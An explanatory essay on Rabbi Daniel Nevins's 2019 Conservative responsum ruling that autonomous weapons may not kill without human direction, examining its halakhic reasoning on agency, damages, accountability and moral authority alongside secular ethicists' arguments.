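# Daniel Nevins on Autonomous Weapons in Jewish Law

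## The 2019 ruling and the weapons it addresses

Daniel Nevins is an American rabbi who writes on technology in Jewish law. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), he ruled that autonomous weapons must not use lethal force against people without human direction. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Committee on Jewish Law and Standards (CJLS), which approves legal opinions for the Conservative movement in Judaism, approved his opinion on June 19, 2019, by 18 votes to none. Only about five of the opinion's 48 pages cover weapons. Most of the rest concerns Sabbath labour, self-driving cars and whether a robot could take part in ritual, but much of the reasoning in the weapons ruling comes from those discussions.

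### Halakhah, responsa and the author

Halakhah is Jewish religious law. Rabbis developed it from the Torah (the five books of Moses), the Talmud (the compilation of ancient rabbinic debate), later codes that organized the Talmud's conclusions, and centuries of individual rulings. It covers theft, injury and homicide as well as prayer and diet, so a rabbi considering a question about weapons has precedents to draw on. Nevins still thinks "law" is a poor translation. On his web page *Jewish Law* he describes halakhah as "a devotional form of walking with God", and in a newspaper profile, the Jewish Standard's *Torah and Technology*, he explained that law is about order and not hurting people, while halakhah also includes kindness, honesty and piety. A halakhic ruling on weapons can therefore condemn conduct for which no court would hold anyone liable.

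A responsum is a rabbi's written, reasoned answer to a question of Jewish law. The rabbi looks for precedents whose facts resemble the new case and argues about how far the resemblance goes. Even the closest precedent for a new technology may differ from it greatly, and much of the dispute over such a responsum is therefore about whether the comparison holds. Nevins draws on a monkey carrying a food parcel, a courtyard that acquires whatever lands in it, and the golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend.

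Nevins came to the subject through medical ethics. As a Harvard undergraduate he interviewed rabbis about withholding life support from the terminally ill, according to the Jewish Standard. As a rabbinical student he served from 1992 as secretary to the committee that later approved his opinion. He became a rabbi in 1994 and joined the committee in 1999, according to his *About* page. After thirteen years with a congregation in Michigan, he ran the rabbinical school of the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York from 2007 to 2021. The seminary's chancellor, Schwartz, called this the school's longest deanship in fifty years in *Rabbi Daniel Nevins to Step Down at End of Academic Year*. He then headed a Jewish school in New Jersey, and the New North London Synagogue has since named him its senior rabbi.

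In 2019, Nevins was the dean responsible for training rabbis and an experienced member of the committee, and he voted for his own paper. His earlier responsa had dealt with brain death, electrical devices on the Sabbath, genetic engineering and cultured meat, but none was mainly about war. He later revised his responsa on technology for a book, *Torah and Technology* (2024). The seminary's library opened *Between the Lines* (2024), its notice of the book, by asking what Judaism teaches about "killer robots".

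### What the committee's approval means

The Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, says on its page *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards* that the committee has twenty-five voting rabbis, plus five lay representatives and a cantor who do not vote. The committee usually hears a paper at two meetings and approves it if six or more members vote in favour. An approved responsum is an official position of the movement. But each rabbi remains the *mara d'atra*, the local authority for their community, and may consider the committee's position and decide otherwise when conditions warrant.

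Approval is weaker than it sounds. It takes only six of the committee's twenty-five votes, so the committee can approve papers that take different positions on the same question. It did something close to this in May 2020, when it approved separate responsa by Nevins and Rabbi Elliot Dorff on whom to treat first in the Covid-19 pandemic, both on the same day. The two rabbis took distinct approaches but agreed on a joint statement of findings. In a blog post about the AI responsum, The Ruminative Rabbi (2019) called the committee the "ultimate arbiter" of what halakhah allows, which is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's own account of the local rabbi's freedom.

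The movement has a few rules that bind every member of the Assembly. Stein, in a history of the movement's prohibition on interfaith marriage, explains that these "Standards of Religious Practice" require both the work of the committee and the Assembly's approval at an annual meeting, and that a rabbi who breaks one usually faces expulsion. Official publications list four, mostly about Jewish identity. The responsum on artificial intelligence is not a Standard, so a Conservative rabbi who defended fully autonomous weapons would be departing from an official position but would not lose membership for it.

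The paper received eighteen votes, three times the number required, and nobody opposed it or abstained. But the members were voting on the whole document, so the vote is little evidence of how closely each of them considered the pages on weapons. Rabbi Pamela Barmash, one of the eighteen, wrote a concurring opinion, *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (2019), but it is entirely about using intelligent machines on the Sabbath.

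The committee has no authority over armies or arms manufacturers. Nevins concedes that governments rarely enforce halakhic rulings, even in Israel, but he points out that religious argument often influences civil law where the law is unsettled. He writes about weapons both for observant Jews who want to know their obligations and for a wider public that is still deciding what to prohibit.

### Where weapons enter the responsum

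The project seems to have begun with cars. In February 2019, when the responsum was still a draft, Nevins (2019) introduced it in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* by asking whether a person who sends for an autonomous vehicle is at fault if it kills someone on the way. The committee's file number, HM 182, reflects that interest in liability. HM stands for *Hoshen Mishpat*, the part of the standard sixteenth-century code that covers business, damages and public responsibility. Section 182 belongs to its laws of agency, which govern acting through another person.

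By June he had three questions for the committee:

1. Are Jews liable under halakhah for what machines do on their behalf, for example work on the Sabbath?
2. Should ethical principles drawn from halakhah go into the design of autonomous systems for transport, medical care, warfare and similar fields, and may such systems make life-or-death decisions?
3. Might a robot perform a religious duty, and could anyone ever treat an artificial agent as a person, or as a Jew?

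Nevins includes weapons in his question about life-or-death decisions, in the same sentence as cars and hospitals. He answers that only human beings have the right and the responsibility to make such decisions. He treats war as one case of the broader question of what a machine may decide. His answer also depends on his other two questions. He needs the law of agency and damages to say who is responsible when a machine kills, and an account of what a person is to say why a machine may not make the decision itself.

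Nevins found very little earlier rabbinic writing to build on. He wrote that halakhic authorities had given the ethics of intelligent machines "negligible engagement". Some scholars had mentioned artificial intelligence without analysing it. Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka had published an article in an Israeli journal on liability for damage by self-driving cars, which Nevins uses at length. On weapons, he cites one Jewish legal study, then unpublished, by the scholar Nadav Berman. The published version, *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Berman 2020), makes the same complaint. It adds that Christian, Islamic and Eastern religious writers had already discussed the challenges of the new technologies, and that the gap in Jewish writing was most serious for autonomous weapons. The two assessments are not entirely independent, since Nevins had read Berman's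 draft and Berman taught at the seminary where Nevins was dean. Still, Nevins does not seem to have overlooked any body of precedent on these weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Nevins takes his definitions from military writing, chiefly from *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Strategists divide an engagement into a cycle of four steps. In his summary, these are observe (search for targets), orient (detect one), decide (choose to engage it) and act (carry out the attack). The cycle can take seconds or hours. The important question is where in the cycle, if anywhere, a person has a say.

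A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs his or her authorisation for each use of force. A person "on the loop" can cancel an attack while the operation is under way. A person "out of the loop" learns of the attack only after the system has carried it out. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is asleep or has lost her radio link, the attack goes ahead in the last two cases but not in the first.

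Nevins says that a person on the loop is "consulted", which might suggest that the machine pauses for a human decision. Berman explains more clearly that the robot selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. The value of that oversight depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. If the weapon finds and strikes its target faster than anyone can read a screen, the operator cannot cancel the strike in practice.

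On this account, a system can be fully autonomous even though people set its goals beforehand and review its results afterwards. Nevins compares this to generals, who set objectives and assess outcomes but leave decisions in the field to soldiers. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier can refuse an order, which will matter for responsibility. He writes that autonomy attracts armies because computers process some kinds of data far faster than people do. He gave a second reason in a later lecture, which The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars* reported. Pilots used to fly drones remotely, watching a video feed and authorising or calling off each attack. After each side learned to jam the other's signals, militaries gave drones their own maps and targeting information so that they could operate without a pilot. A commander may therefore remove people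 from these decisions without wanting to, because the link to them keeps failing.

Nevins also distinguishes "automatic" machines from "autonomous" ones, though not very sharply, and remarks that many uninhabited vehicles are more automatic than autonomous. He quotes Amitai and Oren Etzioni's definition of autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, independently of human input at the time. A land mine that explodes under any sufficient weight is automatic, while a weapon is autonomous if it searches an area, compares its sensor readings with a description of its target and then chooses whether to strike. Berman observes that mines and hand grenades are already autonomous "in a simple sense", but he leaves mines and other static defensive weapons out of his study because he considers them permissible or even obligatory means of self-defence.

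Nevins says that the machines of 2019 mostly followed "if…then" rules within set limits, and could not choose their own goals or refuse an order that fell within those limits. He borrows a chart from the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that plots autonomy against sensitivity to moral considerations. An aircraft's autopilot scores high for autonomy and low for moral sensitivity because it flies the plane by itself but protects the passengers only in the ways its designers built in.

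### Three Israeli systems

Nevins writes that more than 90 nations already used autonomous weapons systems in 2019, though most of the systems were limited to surveillance and only some could respond to a threat with lethal force. He names three systems from Israel, which he calls a leader in the field.

Harpy fits the definition best. Nevins describes it as able to loiter in the air for hours, identifying and attacking enemy radar installations. The *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes a cross between a drone and a missile that "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" radar targets, which covers the whole cycle from observing to acting. The company's product page adds that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is. The company has a commercial reason to call the weapon "fully autonomous", but its brochure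 lists the same sequence of functions as Nevins does. Harpy has to find equipment that emits a radio signal, which is a far narrower task than picking out a person.

His other two examples are less clear. He describes Trophy as a defence system for the Merkava tank that can automatically return fire. This could mean shooting down an incoming rocket, which is an attack on an object, or shooting back at the crew who launched it, which is an attack on people. His ruling treats those cases differently. He describes Guardium as an uninhabited ground vehicle that patrols the Gaza border. This does not establish that the vehicle chooses targets or fires on them, because a vehicle can steer itself while a person controls any gun it carries.

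### Distinction and proportionality

Nevins's worry about such weapons starts from two rules in the secular laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at the fighters. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a proper military target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

To show how distinction could fail, Nevins asks whether an armed robot will reliably tell a child holding an ice cream cone from a soldier pointing a pistol. Both have an arm out and something small in the hand. A person understands the scene at once, but in his view the machine only matches patterns in data. He also fears that a fast, efficient system will not leave time for an ambiguous gesture to become clear. Better sensors and software might solve the ice cream case, and he allows that the whole difficulty may prove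 "merely a technical challenge". Intent, which he mentions in the same passage, is harder to determine. A man carrying a rifle near a border may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, and even a perfect image of the rifle would not show which.

Proportionality requires a different kind of judgment, as an example from Nevins's later lecture, reported by The Jewish Chronicle, illustrates. A drone is sent to destroy an armoured troop carrier standing alone in a field, but by the time it arrives, the carrier is in the middle of a town, surrounded by children. The carrier is still a military target, so a system that checked only for that would strike. To call off the attack, the system would have to detect the children, estimate how many would die, and weigh those deaths against the value of destroying one vehicle.

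## Who is responsible when a machine kills

Suppose a commander releases a weapon set to attack one model of military truck and then loses contact with it. An hour later it destroys a similarly shaped civilian truck and kills the family inside. Nevins would not blame the weapon. He bases this on the laws of agency (shlichut), in which a principal gives an agent a task to carry out. But he developed most of this reasoning for self-driving cars, and not all of it applies to weapons.

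### The argument from agency

The argument starts with a passage in the Talmud (Kiddushin 41b). In Exodus, the whole community of Israel must slaughter the Passover lamb, although only one person can hold the knife. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Karha concluded from this that a person's agent is legally like the person. An agent can therefore arrange a betrothal or buy an animal for someone else, and the act counts as that other person's own.

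The next page (42b) adds the exception that there is no agency for a transgression. If the principal orders something forbidden, the agent is responsible for doing it. The Talmud's reason, in the translation on Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, is that an agent who hears one thing from God and another from a human being should know which to obey. Nevins gives the example of a man who sends someone to fetch an ox from a neighbour's barn. The one who takes the ox is the thief and cannot use the order as a defence, though the sender is still morally to blame for leading him into the theft. The rule extends to murder. The following page, as translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish writings, describes a man who tells his agent to kill someone, and holds the killer liable but the sender exempt.

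Applied directly to a weapon, this rule would exempt the commander and convict the machine. Two Talmudic sages, Ravina and Rav Sama, each limit the rule in a way that prevents this (Bava Metzia 10b). Rabbinic law lets people acquire ownerless property when it lands in their courtyard, even if they never touch it. If the property turns out to have an owner, the courtyard has in effect stolen it. Ravina said that the rule exempts a sender only if the agent is also subject to the prohibition, and Rav Sama said only if the agent could have chosen not to act. A courtyard meets neither condition, so the courtyard's owner is liable.

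The two tests can give different results. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lecture 24*, explains the Talmud's example of a priest who sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorced woman to him. The Torah forbids such a marriage only to priests, so the Israelite breaks no prohibition by acting for the priest, but he is free to refuse. The priest is therefore liable on Ravina's test but not on Rav Sama's. Nevins follows the Talmud's editor in treating the two tests as compatible. On his reading, the sender escapes liability only if the agent could both resist the order and pay the penalty for obeying it.

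The machines of 2019 could do neither, so Nevins concludes that liability stays with the person who appointed them. He writes that whipping a self-driving car for "murdering" a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. He mentions weapons in this part of his opinion only in a parenthesis, where he remarks that the sages saw how the rule could lead to mischief but did not anticipate such weapons.

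The argument still applies easily to a commander who orders a crime. Berman recalls that when King Saul told his guards to kill the priests of Nob, they refused, and Saul had to find another man to do it. A weapon sent against a column of refugees would attack, and the killing would be the commander's own. One explanation of the no-agency rule also supports holding the commander responsible. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira*, some medieval commentators reasoned that a sender cannot be serious about a forbidden order, because he expects the agent to obey God instead. Some authorities therefore allowed an exception for an agent with a record of breaking the law, who would probably do as he was asked. Others rejected the exception because they based the rule on biblical verses instead. If the exception holds, it should cover a weapon, which is more likely to carry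 out the order than a habitual criminal is.

The family in the truck is a harder case because nobody ordered an attack on them. The same page of Kiddushin discusses the misuse of Temple property, one of the few offences a person can commit through an agent. The principal has committed the offence if the agent followed his instructions, but the agent has if he departed from them. Whether the weapon departed from its instructions depends on what counts as the instructions. The commander specified a model of truck, but the software worked from a set of measurements, and the family's truck matched them. If the measurements were the instructions, the weapon followed them, and whoever chose or approved them is at fault. If the instructions were the commander's words, the weapon departed from them, and the fault falls on an agent that cannot be held responsible. Nevins does not discuss an agent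 that misidentifies its target.

### A child carrying fire

The page that gives the no-agency rule also contains another precedent besides the courtyard. It quotes an older ruling about a man who sends fire in the hands of a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind or a child, all of whom the ancient rabbis considered legally incompetent. If the fire does damage, the sender is exempt in human courts but liable before Heaven. Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* states that no one is liable in a human court. Ancient law therefore had an accountability gap, and a roaming weapon resembles the child with the fire more than the courtyard.

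Nevins quotes this ruling in a Hebrew footnote but does not discuss the difficulty. He relies instead on an early commentary on Exodus, which makes an owner liable if he hands his sheep to such a person and they graze in someone else's field. Medieval commentators did notice the conflict with the courtyard case, and Abraham sets out three of their solutions:

- Tosafot, the glosses printed beside the Talmud, say that incompetent people cannot be agents at all, so the sender is exempt.
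- The Ritva says that the man in the ruling only handed over the fire. Had he told the child to burn something, he might have been liable.
- The Nimukei Yosef compares a child too young to tell a pebble from a nut to a courtyard, and so makes the sender liable.

The commander might escape responsibility under the first solution. Under the other two, he would be responsible for any attack he ordered, though the Ritva's distinction makes it unclear whether this includes a mistaken attack. Nevins needs something like the third solution.

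Liability before Heaven is a serious matter. One medieval authority, whom Abraham cites, considered it a real debt that courts do not enforce, and anyone who refused to pay it a robber whose testimony no court should accept. Weber, in *From the Daf*, reports that Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, regarded a person who hires a killer as a murderer who deserves death at the hands of Heaven. The sage Shammai held the sender liable too. His proof was that the prophet Nathan accused King David of killing the soldier Uriah, whose death in battle against the Ammonites David had arranged. OU Torah's *Kiddushin* lists one reading in which Shammai also meant only liability before Heaven. Berman applies the story to autonomous weapons, arguing that distance from the battlefield does not excuse a person from the chain of events he has set in motion. The commander is therefore unlikely to escape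 moral blame in Jewish law, though a court may well not hold him liable.

### Which person?

Agency law assigns liability to the principal, but several people are involved in making and using a modern weapon. Nevins raises this problem for cars, where the principal might be the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. He argues that the person most responsible for the specific action should be liable, and adds that "surely there must be a doctrine of joint or several liability". He does not identify such a doctrine in halakhah.

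Nevins mentions the ordinary division of responsibility for consumer products, in which the maker must build a reliable product and the user must maintain it and follow the directions. On that basis, the manufacturer would be responsible for the family's deaths if it had promised that the weapon could tell the two trucks apart. The commander would be responsible if he had released the weapon somewhere its instructions warned against, such as a district full of similar trucks. But if the manufacturer had disclosed a small error rate, the army had accepted it and the commander had followed the manual, each of them would have a defence. It might also be impossible to find out what went wrong. Nevins notes that deep neural networks, which can have as many as 150 hidden layers between input and output, are "thoroughly inscrutable to people". Berman doubts that anyone could clearly assign responsibility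 for an autonomous weapon to a particular person.

### How the law of damages can excuse everyone

Nevins next turns to the law of damages to ask whether it is fair to hold people liable for machines whose workings they neither understand nor control in detail. People are generally fully responsible for harm they cause by their own force, such as by shooting an arrow. The authorities disagree about less direct harm, such as when a thrown stone bounces and dislodges a second stone. Nevins draws much of this discussion from Sprung and Malka's article on cars, so applying it to weapons is an inference.

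Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, explained why a man who ploughs with an animal on the Sabbath is fully liable, while a man who loads a donkey and drives it along is not. He compared the yoked animal to a tool in a craftsman's hand, whereas the donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to the driver. Sprung and Malka suggest that a self-driving car is like the donkey, since it brakes, turns and changes route by itself. Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz had earlier held people liable for cars and motorized ploughs that they set going, even after they took their hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka answer that a self-driving car acts in ways its user could not have anticipated.

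By Sprung and Malka's comparison, a drone with a remote pilot corresponds to the animal under the yoke, and the commander's weapon corresponds to the donkey. The commander would then bear less responsibility the more independently the weapon acted. This conflicts with Nevins's argument from agency, which keeps liability on the commander because the weapon is a tool with no will of its own.

A second precedent comes from the law of murder (Sanhedrin 77b). Someone who ties up a victim in the path of a stream and releases the water is a murderer, as if he had shot an arrow. If he causes a flood that reaches the victim less directly, the death comes from a "second force" and he is not liable for murder, though Nevins adds that he might be liable for manslaughter. Sprung and Malka reason that damage done by a car on its way to the office could count as second force. A weapon that searches for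 an hour and compares vehicles before striking looks like second force too. However, the commander wants the weapon to destroy something, while the person who calls a car wants to get to work.

That difference in intention does not always determine liability. The same discussion includes a man who sets a dog or a snake on an enemy. Halakhah forbids this but does not treat the bite as damage he caused directly, because the animal controls its own action. The man meant harm and still avoids full liability, which makes this the most troubling precedent for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

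The law also distinguishes two kinds of indirect causation, *grama*, which carries no liability for damages, and *garmei*, which does. Harm generally counts as *garmei* only if it is direct, immediate and certain, and Sprung and Malka expect car accidents to meet none of these conditions. But in discussing the Sabbath, Nevins says that a person who orders a smart machine to do forbidden work is partly responsible under *garmei*, because the work follows immediately from the command. The two views are consistent if responsibility depends on whether the person asked for the result. An attack on the right truck would be like the Sabbath work. The family's deaths are closer to the accident, since the commander did not ask for them and an hour of searching made them neither immediate nor certain. They would probably fall under *grama*, so the commander would owe no damages.

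Some of the reasons for excusing car users do not extend to weapons. Sprung and Malka compare road users to two runners who collide in a park, each of whom knew the risk and had every right to be there. The family had not agreed to share the road with a weapon. Sprung and Malka also excuse users only for freak accidents and failures that they could not have anticipated. Even for cars, Berman expects more of the person in charge than of a bus passenger, including staying alert in populated areas and being ready to slow or stop the car.

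The biblical law of the goring ox offers a firmer basis for holding the commander responsible. Exodus 21:29 holds an owner liable when an ox kills someone if it had gored before and the owner had been warned. Nevins asks whether the distinction between harmless and dangerous animals should apply to machines, but leaves the question open. If it does, a commander who knew that the weapon had confused these trucks before could not call the family's deaths a freak accident.

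### Lichtenstein's warning

Nevins praises Sprung and Malka's account of damages but worries that people could combine autonomous machines with the doctrine of indirect causation to avoid liability for crimes as well as accidents. Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox Talmudist who died in 2015, had already warned of this in lectures on Nahmanides's treatise about indirect damage. (Nevins places the lectures near the end of Lichtenstein's life, while Berman dates the argument to about 2000.) Lichtenstein imagined a thief who commits a robbery by indirect means and owes nothing under the rules. He asked whether a delay between act and result, or the independence of an advanced system, should be enough to separate people from what they have done. Some rabbis had already used such reasoning to relax Sabbath restrictions in cases of need.

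Lichtenstein called on the leading rabbis to use their authority to close the loophole. His appeal suggests he thought that existing law, on at least some views, would let the thief go. This makes it hard to argue that traditional halakhah already holds the commander liable for every mistake his weapon makes.

Nevins takes from Lichtenstein the idea that rabbis might be lenient about ritual, which concerns a person and God, and stricter about acts that can hurt other people. He can therefore treat indirectness as a mitigating factor on the Sabbath but not in war. He also appeals to the commandment in Deuteronomy to do what is "right and good" in God's eyes, which still applies after a person has satisfied every technical rule. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a parallel secular argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that older systems of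 ethics dealt with "the proximate range of action", the nearby effects of what people do to each other. Technology has greatly extended those effects, and he thought responsibility should grow with them. Jonas was writing mainly about the environment, and Nevins extended the point to machines that act on people's behalf.

These are good reasons to close the loophole, but neither Deuteronomy nor Jonas settles whether the commander should pay compensation, lose his post or stand trial, or how much of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

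### Is there an accountability gap?

Nevins applies the idea of responsibility directly to war in only a few sentences. He writes that unless the law requires human permission for attacks on people, "there will be an accountability gap", and commanders might release weapons without fearing personal consequences. This seems to conflict with the argument from agency. If the weapon is only a tool and liability stays with the principal, the commander is responsible and there is no gap.

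The two claims are consistent if the first is about who ought to be held responsible and the second is about who actually will be. Under agency law, a person should be held responsible for the family's deaths, but the law of damages gives that person several ways to avoid liability. Nevins is also partly concerned with deterrence, since a commander who expects to be able to blame the machine may take less care. A commander who has to approve each attack cannot say that the weapon chose the target.

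In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that no one can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose wrongly, and they cannot foresee everything it will do. The commander does not control which target it picks. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, whom commanders do not fully control but who are too young to take the blame. The child carrying fire in the Talmud presents the same problem.

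Sparrow had in mind machines more independent than the rule-following systems Nevins described in 2019. If a weapon reliably follows its rules, its commander controls what it attacks, and Sparrow's argument is weak. The responsibility gap arises with machines that are too independent to be tools but still cannot be held responsible. Nevins imagines an AI assistant that refuses to drive an alcoholic to a liquor store. A weapon that could similarly refuse orders might meet Rav Sama's condition but fail Ravina's. If the two conditions are read separately, Rav Sama's would then excuse the commander and leave nobody responsible.

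One reply to Sparrow relies on command responsibility, the legal doctrine that holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not literally apply, because a weapon cannot commit a crime, but the commander did decide to release a weapon that might confuse two kinds of truck. If civilian trucks of that shape were common in the area, he was reckless. If he had good reason to believe there were none, the deaths were a terrible mistake that a careful human gunner might also make, and there may be no wrong for anyone to answer for. This reply deals with much of the gap in responsibility that Sparrow describes, but it works less well when many people each accept a small risk that seems reasonable and the combined risk is unreasonable.

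Military writers still treat the question as open. Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, asks in *Navigating the Minefield* whether the programmer, the commander or the manufacturer is accountable and, like Nevins, warns that uncertainty weakens the law's power to deter. Bell emphasises the commander, but would also require the people in control to understand the situation and be able to interpret what the system is doing and intervene. Nevins's requirement of human authorisation would at least identify someone who made the decision, but it would not ensure that this person knew enough to make it well. An officer who approved the strike because a screen displayed "military truck" would be easy to name afterwards, but would have had no better chance of saving the family.

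## Why Nevins says only a person may decide to kill

Nevins calls human fallibility one of the strongest ethical arguments for autonomous systems, including weapons. He writes that driver error due to drink, tiredness, distraction and rage causes about 90 per cent of American road deaths. Soldiers share these failings, and fear may cloud their judgment further, whereas machines presumably have none of these problems.

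Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whom Nevins cites, observes that human beings have a poor moral record in war. He thinks autonomous weapons could restrain soldiers' baser instincts by preventing attacks that break international law. Berman, who opposes such weapons, reports that Arkin even considers using them a duty, because they would spare both soldiers and civilians. Yoni Brafman, a colleague of Nevins at the seminary, similarly suggested to him that if machines came to act with more moral consistency than people, using them might be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory".

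Nevins also quotes Michael Saxon and Christopher Korpela, who in 2018 imagined a weapon that distinguishes fighters from civilians, spares the civilians and uses proportionate force. They thought it "seems ideal". Nevins treats this as a challenge to his view, but their weapon keeps a person in the loop, as his own ruling requires. It would challenge his view if it did the same things without that person.

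Nevins answers Arkin with an incident from 1983, when Soviet sensors reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty sensed that something was wrong and looked for radar confirmation before raising the alarm. Nevins asks whether an automated system would have waited. The case shows that human doubt can prevent a catastrophe, though not how often it does. Calm does not guarantee restraint either. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide often involved dispassionate killing. The perpetrators sorted people by certain characteristics and spread responsibility across a system. Renic and Schwarz see a similar process in autonomous weapons. If they are right, some of war's worst crimes could still happen without rage.

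### The pursuer and the least force

Nevins tests the ideal weapon against the law of the pursuer (rodef), which lets others use force to stop someone who is about to kill. In the First Book of Samuel, King Saul hunts David. David surprises Saul in a cave but cuts off a corner of his robe instead of killing him. In the Talmud (Berakhot 62b), David tells Saul that Saul deserved to die as a pursuer, because the Torah tells people to strike first at anyone who is coming to kill them.

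Nevins takes David's restraint as the model for a limit on this permission. Maimonides wrote in his Laws of Murder (chapter 1) that anyone who could have stopped a pursuer by injuring a limb, but killed him instead, is a shedder of blood who deserves death, although no court will execute him. So a defender has to consider before shooting whether a lesser injury would stop the pursuer.

This rule does not clearly count against machines. A soldier under fire may shoot too early to protect his own life, whereas a robot could wait, or even let the other side shoot first, and risk only equipment. Maimonides was also describing a rescuer, who uses force to save somebody else, and a robot guarding a village would be in roughly that position. The rule certainly excludes a robot that could only kill, but a robot with other means might be able to apply it.

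Nevins adds that Jewish law is exceptionally cautious about the evidence needed to justify killing. Rabbinic courts could execute a murderer only on proof that was almost impossible to obtain. Berman points to Deuteronomy 17, which requires at least two witnesses and makes them strike the first blow. He would require at least two soldiers to be present whenever an army uses an offensive drone. But these are rules for trials, and the pursuer is an exception to them. As Nevins says, a defender may kill him without warning. The comparison with a trial better suits a planned strike on a known person, since the planners may have days to check their evidence.

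Nevins uses a third source when he discusses cars. A man told the Talmudic sage Rava that the lord of his town had ordered him to kill someone or die himself (Pesahim 25b). Rava said he must let himself be killed, and asked, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?" Nevins concludes that a car should never intentionally kill one person to save another. He does not apply the story to weapons, though it would raise a problem for any system that sacrificed foreign civilians to save people on its own side. But Rava's rule limits what people may decide, so it cannot explain why people may make decisions that machines may not.

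### Judging well and having the right to judge

Nevins draws two claims from these sources, and they need separate defences. The first is that machines judge badly because they match patterns without understanding what is happening, though he allows that better technology might change this. The second is that machines have no authority over human life, however well they judge.

Nevins bases the second claim on an account of moral agency. A moral agent, he writes, has a body and a sense of self, knows that it will die, and can feel guilt and answer for what it does. Machines may calculate and even speak, but they cannot "feel responsible, fear failure, or love". One objection is that some soldiers feel no guilt either. Nevins says that people who cannot form responsible relationships still belong to a class of beings who can. A soldier's authority must then come from being human, whatever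 he feels. That answers the objection, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that being human matters in this way.

Abraham, in *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil* (2018), doubts this. He thinks the fear of autonomous weapons is largely a phobia. He argues that people dread being at the mercy of another kind of creature and then look for respectable reasons to object. They would rather trust familiar human murderers than an unfamiliar machine that might kill fewer people. He supports regulating these weapons like any others, but sees no reason to assume that a machine would choose worse than a person. He may be right about why many people object, but that doesn't show that their objections are wrong.

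Shlomo Brody, who writes on Jewish military ethics, describes a case in Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* (2023). In September 2003 the leaders of Hamas met in a three-storey building in Gaza, and Israel could have killed them all with one large bomb. The army's chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, urged the prime minister to call off the strike because dozens of civilians might die. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service, thought it was justified. Both men had a parent who had survived the Holocaust, and they drew opposite lessons from it. Israel fired a smaller missile into the third floor, but the meeting was on the first and the Hamas leaders escaped.

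Brody lists nine values in Jewish writing on war, including the dignity of every human being, courage, and a nation's duty to its own people. None always outranks the others, so he thinks no algorithm can be relied on to settle every case. A machine might choose as well as Yaalon or Dichter did, but in his view it could not give a moral account of the choice, explaining why one value came first and learning from the result.

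Machines can now produce such explanations on request. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision, but the same is true of people. Nevins quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who writes that we often act without knowing why and make up reasons later. Brody's argument is stronger when applied to the people who hand the decision over. A government that leaves such choices to a machine no longer has to argue about them, and may lose the ability to do so.

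Brody assumes a machine that does as well as people, while Brafman assumes one that does better. If Brafman's machine would have spared ten families whom human officers would have killed, a rule against using it needs a strong justification. Abraham asks whether saving lives is not worth having nobody to put on trial, and the same question applies to Brody's moral accounting. Nevins writes that in Jewish law saving life overrides even the Torah's prohibitions on Sabbath work, so a rule reserving lethal decisions to people would have to be more important than those prohibitions. Saving life does not override the prohibition on murder, as Rava's answer shows. But if a soldier could lawfully have made the same attack, calling it murder when a machine makes it assumes the conclusion. Nevins reports Brafman's argument but does not answer this version of it.

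Nevins's own guidance on cars also complicates his claim about authority. He writes that people should be consulted in any life-or-death situation unless the delay would itself endanger life. A car may therefore decide, in the last second before a crash, whom to put at risk. He could reply that the car is meant to avoid a death, while the weapon is meant to cause one. Brody instead distinguishes the two by arguing that a driver in an emergency has no time for moral thought, so an algorithm replaces very little of it. By that reasoning, a machine returning fire also replaces very little. Brody's case is strongest against planned attacks, where there was time to think.

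The claim can also be made on secular grounds. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a secular argument against autonomous weapons that is meant to hold even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do.

### What depended on the machines of 2019

Nevins hedged several of his premises with words such as "currently" and "at this stage". Part of his description of machines was already out of date, because it treated them as followers of fixed rules. Abraham had complained a year earlier that critics of autonomous weapons imagined machines following a rigid list of instructions, when engineers were training networks to generalise from examples, roughly as people do.

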